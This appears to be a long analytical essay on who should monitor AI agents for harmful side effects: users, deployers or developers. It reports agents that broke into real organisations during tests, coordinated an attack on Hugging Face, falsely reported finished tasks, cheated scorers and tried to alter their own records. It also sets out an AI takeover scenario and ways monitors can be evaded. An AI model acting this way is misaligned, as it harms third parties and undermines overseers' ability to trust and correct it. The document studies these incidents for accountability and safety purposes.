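After OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were doing hacking exercises that were meant to have fictional targets, but somebody had configured the tests wrongly, which let the models reach real systems over the internet. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates the incidents to between April and July, so the earliest may have gone unreported for about three months.

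*Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three affected organisations hadn't noticed the harm. Anthropic was better placed than most of the victims to find it, but looked only after another company's agents had been caught attacking Hugging Face. If Hugging Face had missed that attack, Anthropic might have had no particular reason to search.

Anthropic found the three incidents among 141,006 test runs, or about one in every 47,000. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, adds that the incidents involved three models, each of which behaved differently once there was evidence that its target was real. The faulty set-up is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. An agent that stops when it sees a real company's data causes much less harm than one that carries on, even if both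 started from the same developer mistake.

### How often agents cross a line

The figure of one incident in 47,000 runs covers only break-ins at real organisations. Broader definitions give higher rates. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. All 19 occurred in 10 of the runs, so about 92% of the runs had none.

METR had published a wider survey in May 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, using non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the survey's 44 incidents, in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, for instance by inventing results, leaving a test environment or trying to cover their tracks. The survey shows that the problem isn't confined to one company, but calculating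 how often it occurs would also require knowing how many runs went well.

During the July incident, OpenAI was running at least tens of thousands of agents, and 1,200 of them were on the message board. That is 6% if there were 20,000 agents, and less if there were more. But more than nine in ten of the agents on the board when the attack gathered pace joined it. A test of isolated agents would have measured something closer to the 6% and missed the much higher rate among agents on the board, as Hammond and colleagues warned.

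After the incident, OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure how often agents break a constraint to reach a target. It gave agents the same kind of hacking task and counted how often they compromised systems outside it. It also compared the sparse instructions used in research with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get in Codex, its coding product. The customer version could reduce the tendency to attack other systems to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI also had a second model review actions from the July runs, and that model would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

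These results give the strongest support to the view that the effects will stay limited, since they suggest that cheap measures prevent most of the harm. But they are preliminary and come from OpenAI, whose reputation is at stake, and OpenAI reports the reduction without the original rate. To use invented figures, if agents attacked other systems in 5% of impossible tasks and the safeguards cut this to 0.05%, a million such tasks would still lead to 500 attacks. The reviewing model was also checking runs that OpenAI already knew were bad, which is easier than finding a new kind of misconduct.

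### Agents that report success when they have failed

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in conditions closer to everyday use. It used six agents, four running on Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner and its own virtual computer and storage, and most had an email account. They could talk to people and other agents on Discord, a chat service. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers trying to trick them.

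The study describes eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. Some used computing resources without limit. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so to protect a secret it disabled its whole email program, without properly checking that the secret was gone.

Several agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed they had not. This matters most to the question of who notices, because many users see only the agent's report, even though they are supposed to be the people who see its work up close. If the report is wrong, these users know no more than anybody else. Checking the computer takes time and often some technical skill, and people delegate partly to save that time.

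The study can't show how common such failures are, because Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, and one example is enough to prove a weakness exists. Many of the cases began with somebody trying to cause trouble, which makes them closer to misuse than to side effects. The study includes five further cases in which the agents did not fail, for example by refusing to help fake an email or by rejecting attempts at manipulation.

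The study also provides some evidence against the fear of tireless planners. In February 2026, its agents rarely used their freedom to act alone. They kept asking for detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to work independently, and much of their scheduled work failed to start because of software faults. OpenAI's research model behaved very differently in July. The agents in the study ran on models chosen for their strength at this kind of work, so the difference is probably largely due to the research model's training in persistence and the large budgets OpenAI gave it.

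### Cotra's reading and a calmer one

Ajeya Cotra's own conclusion is more alarming than the joint report's. She says that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the July incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. In the earlier cases, a single agent might edit a test or open an answer file. In July, over a thousand agents worked on shared projects that outlasted any one of them, took risks for each other and tried to alter their own records.

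Cotra expects that within about six months the best agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of agents running inside an AI company. She thinks it plausible that the group could then bring in newer, more capable models and weaken the systems meant to catch it. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group might gain control of how the next models were built, and governments and armies could by then depend on those models. She also doubts that people will get such a clear warning again, because these agents were trying to fool a scorer and made little effort to hide from humans.

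During another test at OpenAI on 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left on the server. Nobody had recruited these agents, but they used the material to regain administrator rights that OpenAI did not yet know it needed to revoke. Misconduct can apparently outlast both the agents and the model that began it, even if no agent plans for this.

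Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, takes a milder view. He told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was exploring what it could do, with some caution. Narayanan and Kapoor can also point to two signs that a group like this is far from able to control a company: the agents spent days trying to deceive a checker that didn't exist, and the whole effort shrank as soon as its coordinators stopped running.

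"Halfway" is an impression, since nobody has a way to measure the distance to a takeover. Cotra's later steps require agents to keep a shared aim for months or years and to hide it from people who are looking for it, and the record contains no example of either. Her point about visibility is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's agents posted 70,000 messages and files on the company's own server, overloaded an earlier version of that server until it crashed, and wrote down what they were doing and why. OpenAI still learned what they had done only through an outside company and a chance exchange about cancelled logins.

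## The case for making users and deploying organisations responsible

A planning agent does nothing until somebody gives it a goal. The simplest reason to make users and deployers responsible for watching their agents is that they started the plan and wanted its result. In the phone contract example, the user, not the developer, decides to pursue a lower bill and gives the agent access to an email inbox and a bank account. The user also gets the savings and can stop the agent at any time.

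Users and deployers also know things that nobody else does. The user knows that his father wears an emergency alarm, and a hospital's pharmacists know which medicines have no substitute. A developer whose model runs millions of tasks a day doesn't know about the father, and a regulator would learn about him only through a complaint.

### The choice of goal and the power to refuse

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, bases the argument on Promise Theory, which describes systems whose parts act independently and cannot make promises on each other's behalf. He argues from this that the power to choose always lies with whoever receives a service, which he calls the Downstream Principle. When a language model proposes a step, the software around it can decline, so the owner of that software has the ultimate responsibility for shielding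 the user from harm and cleaning up any mess that affects others. The end user has the final responsibility for having used the service.

But the power to refuse an AI system's plan is of little use to users who can't tell what they are accepting. Burgess himself warns against looking for a human scapegoat, because there may be no traceable link between an agent's decision and any particular person.

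*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) separates "goal autonomy", which only the human user has, from "solution autonomy", which the user grants to the agent. A person who tells an agent to knock a rival's website offline has chosen a harmful goal and deserves the blame. A harmful side effect comes from the means, which the user left to the agent. Having chosen the goal is then a weak reason to blame the user, but a better reason to give them a duty to watch for side effects, since people who let a machine choose the means know that they haven't checked them. We similarly expect dog owners to watch their dogs, even though they don't choose whom the dogs bite.

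### Software as its owner's instrument

The law already tends to attribute what software does to the people who use it. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by an American law firm, cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the law on people who act for others. Under the Restatement, a computer program is not a legal agent but an instrument of the person using it. This rule is stricter than the one for employees, because an employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee was pursuing his own business, and a company can't use that defence for a tool.

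Contract law is similar. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, software can bind its owner by placing an order, even if no human reviewed it. A United Nations model law on automated contracting, which Reed and colleagues cite, also makes the user responsible, unless the other party knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way.

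According to an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, courts are also likely to borrow from the law on human agents and ask whether the user or deployer authorised the conduct. A user can authorise something by an explicit command or a permission setting, or implicitly, by repeatedly letting the agent do that kind of task. A business that puts an agent on its website may be bound because customers reasonably assume that the agent speaks for it. Somebody who knowingly keeps the benefit of an unauthorised act may count as having approved it afterwards, which is called ratification. A user who discovers the dead alarm and keeps the cheap contract might therefore have ratified the cancellation. This is awkward because a user who never checks for side effects cannot ratify them.

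None of this makes users liable for everything. Reed and colleagues point out that responsibility for agents and machines generally depends on which risks people could foresee and what precautions they took. Since January 2026, a Californian law, AB 316, has prevented defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, and foreseeability is often in dispute when an AI agent chose the means.

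### Amazon v. Perplexity

In 2026 an American appeals court had to decide who is acting when an AI agent shops for a user. Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has a built-in agent called the Assistant that can find and order goods on Amazon. The Assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that it would not allow this. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. It argued that Perplexity was entering Amazon's computers because Perplexity's servers directed the agent. In March 2026 a district judge found that Amazon would probably win and temporarily barred the Assistant from the site.

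The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban on 4 August. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and "whoever" means a person or an organisation. Judge Smith (2026) wrote for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person". The court concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon, with the tool's help, because Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes the ruling as the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents may access online platforms for their users. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's further attempt to block the Assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

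The judges kept the ruling narrow. They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (the law of compensation for wrongful harm), or whether a company with more control over its agent might count as the one gaining access. ZwillGen, a law firm, expects the second question to matter more as agents become more autonomous and harder to describe as tools that a user directs.

The court also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users guilty of aiding a crime. But under the court's own answer, the user is the one accessing Amazon, so Amazon might have claims against the user, as the law teacher Eric Goldman points out in comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The court noted that Amazon can still restrict access through its terms of service.

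The case was easy in one important respect, because the users had asked the Assistant to go to Amazon. Suppose instead that an agent sent to buy a kettle finds a stranger's password and uses it to log in to their account. The user can hardly be said to have accessed that account intentionally. Nor can the agent, which in law is only a tool, and its maker gave no such order. Dickinson Wright notes that hacking laws are hard to apply to a company that had no idea what its agent was doing. Treating the agent as an instrument therefore works well when it does what its user asked, but much less well when it uses harmful means that nobody chose.

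### The duty to monitor in Europe and Singapore

Those legal rules mostly settle who is responsible after a harm, while Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act creates a duty to watch for problems during use. Organisations that deploy a high-risk AI system must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system's operation. If they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the public authority without undue delay. They must also keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months.

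"High-risk" covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and the running of critical infrastructure. Article 26 would not cover the phone contract, both because it is not a high-risk use and because people who use AI for personal purposes have no duty under the article. A firm that used an agent to order machine parts would probably have no such duty either. Deployers also base their monitoring on the provider's instructions, so they are most likely to find the problems that the provider has told them about.

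The duty was set to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the EU has postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It applies to far more agents than Article 26, but it is voluntary, so a company in a hurry can ignore it. The authority advises organisations to choose suitable tasks for agents, limit the agents' tools and data before they start, and have a person approve significant steps, especially irreversible ones. It also advises them to test and monitor their agents, and to explain to users what the agents can do and how to supervise them. This comes closer to guarding against side effects, because it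 doesn't depend on somebody having classified the task as dangerous in advance.

### Contracts that make the customer responsible

Developers can also move responsibility to their customers by contract. According to the law firm Dickinson Wright, the updated commercial terms of one of the biggest builders of agents, which it doesn't name, make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The firm contrasts this with the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that two American senators announced in October 2026. Under the bill, both the companies that build agents and those that run them could be liable for hacking.

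Such a term affects outsiders less than its wording suggests. According to the Mondaq article, a contract between a vendor and a business doesn't bind consumers or regulators, and courts may scrutinise a disclaimer by a company that in practice designed or controlled the agent. If a hospital's agent harms a patient, the patient, who never agreed to the term, may still be able to sue the developer. But the term may make it harder for the hospital to recover its own losses.

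The stronger objection is that a contract can transfer the cost of a mistake but not the knowledge needed to prevent it. Reed and colleagues write that developers know their models' limitations and common failures, while users know their own circumstances but may not know about those failures. A large bank can negotiate for audit rights or for a promise that the vendor will cover certain losses, but a small travel agency will probably accept the terms as offered.

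### Whether a user can see the danger in a plan

Making users responsible for watching for these effects makes sense only if users can see the danger when they look. Holden Karnofsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in 2012, long before planning agents were on sale.

Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised Yudkowsky's employer in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. He thought it had neglected the difference between an "agent", which carries out the best action it finds, and a "tool", such as Google Maps, which only displays that action with its likely results and some good alternatives. If very capable AI could work as a tool, people might not have to give it the right values first.

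Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that a driver can check a route because nearly everything that matters about it fits on the map. A plan to cure a disease or reorganise an economy has far more consequences than a screen can show, so the tool has to choose which ones to show. To choose well, it needs to know which consequences its user would care about, which is much the same problem as giving an agent the right goal. If it chooses badly, it may leave out a consequence that would have made the user reject the plan.

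The phone contract shows the problem on a small scale. A cautious agent might display "Switch to the new contract, cancel the old one and save £11 a month" and wait for approval. The user knows about his father's alarm, but nothing on the screen reminds him of it, so he would press "yes".

Karnofsky's proposal still has value because a user can question a tool, ask who else uses the old contract, or have another system look for objections. Any of these might bring up the alarm, whereas an agent that acts at once gives the user no time to ask. But somebody has to suspect where the trouble might be before asking about it. This is easier for a phone contract than for a plan large enough to threaten humanity, whose worst consequences may be unlike any seen before. Showing the user a plan that dangerous therefore gives people less protection.

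### Approval without attention

People may miss a danger even when it is on the screen. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's recommendations. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These participants did worse at monitoring than those without the aid. They missed events that the aid didn't flag, and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. In a 2010 review of such research, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts are also prone to automation bias, and that training or instructions can't prevent it.

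An experiment that Reed and colleagues cite bears more directly on side effects. In *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) found that people followed advice labelled as coming from an AI even when it contradicted the available information and their own judgment. This often harmed third parties as well as the people taking the advice.

Some of the most useful figures on planning agents come from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which by default asks for approval before it takes certain actions. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approve 93% of these requests. This doesn't show how many requests they read, since most may have deserved approval, but people who almost always approve have little reason to keep reading. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported that new users let the agent act without asking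 in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%.

The same study found that experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Instead of approving every step, they seem to let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. This may well be a better use of their attention, but it also means that they rarely catch a harmful step that looks normal. Most of them are also programmers, who can understand more of what their agent is doing than the average person can.

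Human supervision is limited by more than attention. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, and METR published his evidence as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that he told the senators that agents act so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

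A rough calculation supports him. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took about 17,600 actions. At ten seconds each, one person would need 49 hours to read them all. A small team could manage that if it knew which agents' actions to read. But OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 of them had taken 1,000 actions each (an invented figure), one person working full time would need about 28 years to read everything.

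Even the companies that build agents don't seem to supervise them closely. According to a METR report summarised in Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, agents inside AI companies often had permissions comparable to those of human employees, and METR knew of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of what they did. If these companies don't supervise their agents closely, their customers are unlikely to do much better.

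### Moral crumple zones

Putting a person in charge of an agent they can't really supervise may itself do harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared such people to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" protects the technological system and its makers, because the blame falls on the nearest human operator, who may have had only limited control. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. The autopilot had switched itself off after ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots used to automated flight suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. Much of the public discussion was about their mistakes.

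The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 also fits the description. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit her as she crossed a road. Its software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. Vasquez bore some blame, since watching the road was her job. But Uber had decided to rely on a human monitor despite decades of research showing that people are bad at monitoring automation.

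The equivalent in an office is an employee who approves 200 of an agent's actions a day and is blamed when the next one causes harm. A company might even keep someone in this role mainly to take the blame, which would satisfy a rule requiring human oversight without making anyone safer. Before blaming the employee, an investigator should ask whether they had the information to recognise the danger, the time to consider it and the authority to stop the agent.

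### What organisations can do that individuals can't

Most of these objections are stronger against individual users than against deployers. An organisation can hire specialists, run a second model over every log and have people read the cases that model flags, so it doesn't have to depend on one tired person. It can also restrict its agents' access and spending, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and those limits still apply when nobody is watching.

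Deployers also have relevant experience, since they already answer for employees whose work they can't fully watch. They manage this with budgets, audits, and rules requiring two signatures on large payments. Reed and colleagues accept part of this comparison but think agents are less predictable than staff, because agents don't reason as people do and give unreliable explanations of their decisions. An agent's tolerance for particular risks may also differ from its user's in ways that are hard to detect.

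They add that many deployers are smaller and less technically capable than the developers they buy from. Suppliers may keep what they know about risks confidential or may not know that they have created any, and some risks appear only when parts from several suppliers interact. Reed and colleagues would therefore keep the organisation that uses the agent primarily responsible, but give its suppliers a share according to what each knew, controlled and could have prevented. (Microsoft funded the research, though this conclusion would put more of the burden on companies like Microsoft.)

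It seems sensible to expect more of organisations than of individuals. It is reasonable to expect a hospital or bank to limit its agents' access, monitor them, stop them when something goes wrong, and not use them where it can't do these things. Individuals can reasonably be expected to give an agent no more access than the task needs, think about who else depends on whatever it is about to change, and report any harm they notice. If individuals had to examine every plan for remote consequences, most would fail, and the duty would mainly determine whom to blame.

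### What checking a single run can show

Monitoring an agent's runs is a good way to find misconduct within one task. A reviewer can see that an agent used a password nobody gave it, or cancelled a contract that a second person depended on. The reviewer can also catch a false claim of success by comparing the agent's report with the state of the computer. These checks would prevent many side effects, and a large deployer could easily carry them out.

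Users and deploying organisations would miss the parts shortage, but a deployer could still help without understanding its cause. It can see in its log that the agent's orders climb every week while the firm's needs stay the same. If all 10,000 firms capped their orders at 110, the growth would stop, even though no firm had seen the whole pattern.

However, a firm that acts alone does badly. By week 25, the suppliers can fill only 48% of each order. If a conscientious manager reads the log, sees that the firm needs 100 parts and orders 100, the firm will receive 48. The assembly line will then stand idle for about half the week, and the manager will have every reason to let the agent go back to ordering 210.

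## The case for making developers responsible

If one company's model ran all 10,000 of those ordering agents, that company could end the shortage in a day by telling every agent to order what its firm had used the week before. Orders would fall from 2,105,000 to 1,000,000, which the suppliers could fill, and no conscientious manager would receive only 48 parts.

The developer decides how its agents tend to behave and can change every copy at once, which no user can do. If the agents run on its own servers, it can also compare millions of runs, while each user sees only their own. It earns money from all of those runs, so it seems fair to expect it to look for the harm they do to other people.

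### What a developer controls

Some of the best evidence that developers shape these tendencies comes from an experiment in Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 training environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring) in which it could earn its reward by cheating, then tested it in simulations based partly on that summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack other organisations' simulated systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models went nearly as far.

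The experiment changed only the model's training, which no customer can inspect, and the model became willing to harm outsiders. A second language model simulated the results of every action, so the tests put no real system at risk, but the tested model may have detected the simulation. Anthropic also doubts that cheating in training is the only cause of such behaviour.

Developers can also undo what a model has learned. In February 2026 Anthropic threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after it saw signs of cheating. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that didn't mention one. In April the company stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults.

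Shavit and colleagues suggest a gentler use of the same power. Developers could give agents common-sense defaults, such as assuming that users would rather not spend money, and a habit of choosing the least disruptive way to reach a goal. An agent with that habit might keep the old phone contract running until somebody confirmed that nothing else depended on it. But Shavit and colleagues write that a developer can't yet guarantee how its model will behave in somebody else's product.

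### Hilbert's five layers

Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, has tried to turn this kind of reasoning into a general method. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (PNAS, 2026), he argues that an AI system is never solely to blame, because every system starts from an objective that people chose. He traces its behaviour back through five layers of human choice. The last column of the table applies these layers to the phone contract.

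| Layer | What people choose | Who chooses | In the phone contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The objective that training rewards | Investors and the developer | Reward the agent for completed tasks |
| 1 | Training data, design and feedback | The developer | Whether the agent learns to ask who else uses a contract |
| 2 | Purpose, audience, instructions and safeguards | The deployer | Whether the agent may cancel contracts without approval |
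| 3 | The particular request | The user | "Get me a better mobile phone contract" |
| 4 | Care after release | Users and operators | Noticing that the alarm is dead |

At each layer, Hilbert asks whether somebody made an intentional choice, whether that choice caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and how large that person's share of the responsibility is. The more specifically somebody intended the result, the more responsible they are. He compares this to making dice. Someone who makes a die with the same number on every face knows what it will roll. The maker of a fair die doesn't choose any particular roll, but does choose which rolls are possible and how likely they are. A language model is like a die with an astronomical number of faces. Its developer didn't choose the harmful output, so the developer's responsibility depends on whether that kind of harm was foreseeable and whether a reasonable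 alternative design would have made it less likely.

This test is harder on developers than on users because a developer's agents carry out far more tasks than any one user delegates. Suppose an agent does serious harm in 0.01% of its tasks. Somebody who delegates 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of seeing this happen, and could honestly call it a freak accident. A developer whose agents carry out ten million tasks can't honestly say the same, because it should expect 1,000 cases.

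Hilbert also claims that the chain of human choices never breaks, even when an agent does something nobody expected. If an agent breaks into another company to reach a goal people gave it, he thinks this deepens their responsibility for the goal. He cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that people intend the means they take to their ends. Her account doesn't fit delegated planning very well, because the agent chooses the means. An unbroken chain means there is always somebody to question, but that person may not have been able to foresee the harm.

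A developer's responsibility therefore depends heavily on how broadly a court defines the kind of harm. Every developer has known since July 2026 at the latest that an agent might break into another company's computers. Probably nobody has listed the risk that an agent might disable a medical alarm by cancelling a phone contract. "Harming someone who isn't the user" covers both cases, but it is so broad that developers would have to answer for nearly everything.

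The framework also gives less support than one might expect for making developers responsible for monitoring. Hilbert's table assigns care after release to users and operators, although he compares a company's duty to monitor its agents to that of parents who learn that their child bullies others online. Shavit and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, likewise expected deployers and users to set up automatic monitoring. They gave developers a larger role in testing models and setting their defaults, and said they had no strong recommendations yet on how to structure accountability.

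Both works leave developers with a good reason to watch for these effects, but it comes more from running the agents than from training the model. A developer that hosts its own model is also partly a deployer and has the records of what the agents did.

### How fleet monitoring works

Monitoring starts with a log of each run, in which the developer's system stores the instructions, the agent's written reasoning (its *chain of thought*), the commands it gives to its tools and the results. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets the goal of monitoring every workload in which a model is connected to tools. The uses it names (training, evaluations and the coding agents that OpenAI's staff use) are all internal.

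A second AI model then reads the logs and selects suspicious runs. OpenAI's monitors look for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage, destructive behaviour and attempts to bypass safeguards. Some monitors act while the agent is still working. In risky evaluations, Anthropic uses a classifier, a program that labels actions acceptable or unacceptable, to detect attempts to escape the test. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Other monitors read the log afterwards, too late to prevent any harm they detect.

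Humans review very few runs. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that an earlier OpenAI system monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because OpenAI's staff were testing the system, and no real session triggered an alert of the highest severity.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic similarly narrowed a search for misuse. Its review flagged 1,197 chats as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random 30 of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

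OpenAI aims to notify its security and research staff within 30 minutes of a concerning event. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can stop the experiment. If the team can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects the team to pause the activity. The company is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers.

OpenAI says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made the claim already knowing what to look for. In June, OpenAI received a real alert, and its staff let the test continue.

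### Flags that people dismiss

False alarms make it hard for people to respond well. Suppose a developer's agents carry out ten million tasks a day, and 100 of these do serious harm. A monitor catches 90 of the harmful tasks and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the harmless ones. It produces about 10,090 flags a day, of which fewer than 1% are correct. If each flag took five minutes to read, the developer would need 105 full-time reviewers, who would learn from experience that nearly every flag is false.

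Anthropic's automated monitors flagged some faulty training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

Reviewing only a sample of logs takes less work, but it can miss rare harms. Before July 2026, Anthropic monitored some risky evaluations in real time, but for most it reviewed only a sample of the logs afterwards. If each of its three break-ins happened in a single run, a random sample of 10% would have had about a 73% chance of missing all three.

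Shavit and colleagues estimate that having the same model review everything an agent writes may double the computing bill, and they expect competition to push companies towards less monitoring. A smaller model is cheaper but may not be able to interpret what the agent is doing. The agent and the monitor might also be vulnerable to the same attack, such as a hidden instruction in a web page that takes over the agent and then the monitor that reads its log.

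Monitoring during training may also teach a model to avoid getting caught, if the model loses reward whenever the monitor catches it misbehaving. Anthropic says it modified its classifier for training environments to avoid encouraging this.

### Looking for patterns

Most of this is monitoring of individual runs, done on a very large scale. OpenAI's list of warning signs would catch an agent that stole a password, but not 300,000 agents switching to the same cheap phone tariff, because none of them is deceiving anyone or breaking a rule. Anthropic does run classifiers on customers' inputs and outputs for its released models, but the ones it describes are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing malware.

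To detect the phone rush, a developer would have to count its agents' requests. It could record which companies the agents contact and what they request, then compare each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks. If requests to one phone company rose a thousandfold, the monitoring system would alert someone. The developer could then delay each switch by a random number of days, up to 100, so that the transfer system would receive about 3,000 extra requests a day, which it could probably handle.

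But if the new contract saves £11 a month, the average user loses about £18 by waiting 50 days. The developer's agents would be acting slightly against their users' interests to protect strangers, and a rival whose agents switched at once would look better by comparison. A developer might also use the power to delay plans to favour a business partner. It is harder to decide whether a developer should be able to hold back its customers' plans at all than whether it should look for patterns.

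### What monitoring reveals about users

If a log shows that a father depends on an emergency alarm, it also reveals that he is ill. Shavit and colleagues warn that keeping such records creates a privacy risk, that people may censor themselves if they know somebody is reading, and that governments, especially authoritarian ones, could use monitoring to control people. An agent's log can reveal more than a chat because the agent may have read years of email to complete one task.

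The privacy objection is weaker when a developer only counts requests across runs. To notice the rush to one tariff, a developer needs the phone company's name, the type of request and the time, but not the users' names or messages. Businesses might still object, since the size of an order can be a trade secret. Privacy is a bigger problem when the developer looks for side effects of a single plan, because that requires reading what the user and the agent wrote. A deployer such as a hospital already holds its own records and can do this without sending them elsewhere. This suggests that deployers should read individual runs and developers should mainly count across them, though runs in which agents break into computers may be dangerous enough for developers to read too.

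### Models that anyone can download

Developers of *open-weight* models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can then run the model on their own computers, so the developer can't change or withdraw the copies and receives no logs from them, which makes fleet monitoring impossible.

Open models are also close behind the best closed ones. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to soon have capabilities comparable to those used in the July attack. If monitoring made closed models slower or more intrusive, some users would switch to open ones, and the developers of closed models would see less of how people use AI.

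Hilbert would shift some liability from a developer to anyone downstream who removes the developer's safeguards. This seems right for deliberate changes, but it works less well for a fault that was in the model from the start and that ten thousand small firms have copied. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a proposal by three Harvard researchers to classify AI systems as medieval English law classified animals, by how dangerous they are and whether they have an owner. A city's chatbot is like a pet dog, whose owner pays for the damage. An open model that thousands of people have copied and modified is more like a fox, which nobody owns and people largely tolerate. Wolves also had no owner, but they were dangerous, and the law didn't tolerate them.

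A developer can still test an open model before publishing it. Because the developer can't fix its mistakes afterwards, it arguably has to be more careful at that stage than the developer of a closed model. But a very capable planner is more likely to defeat tests before release than any other part of the process.

### Chains of agents from several companies

Even developers of closed models can miss harm that arises when agents deal with one another. Suppose a hospital's agent, which runs on developer A's model, asks a broker's agent for 5,000 syringes by Friday. The broker's agent, which runs on developer B's model, passes the request to a warehouse's agent, which runs on developer C's model. Because the request is urgent, the warehouse's agent fills it with a consignment reserved for a second hospital. A's log shows a successful purchase, B's shows a successful sale, and C's shows a sensible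 decision about priorities, but none of them shows that the second hospital ran out of syringes.

If every agent passed on a reference number with its request, an investigator could link the three logs afterwards. But to prevent the shortage, someone would have to compare the logs while the agents were still working.

Hilbert suggests a way to divide the costs in such cases. Under the American Superfund law for cleaning up hazardous waste, each company that contributed to the pollution is liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. A similar rule would spare the second hospital from working out which of three models was at fault, though compensation would still come only after the patients had gone without.

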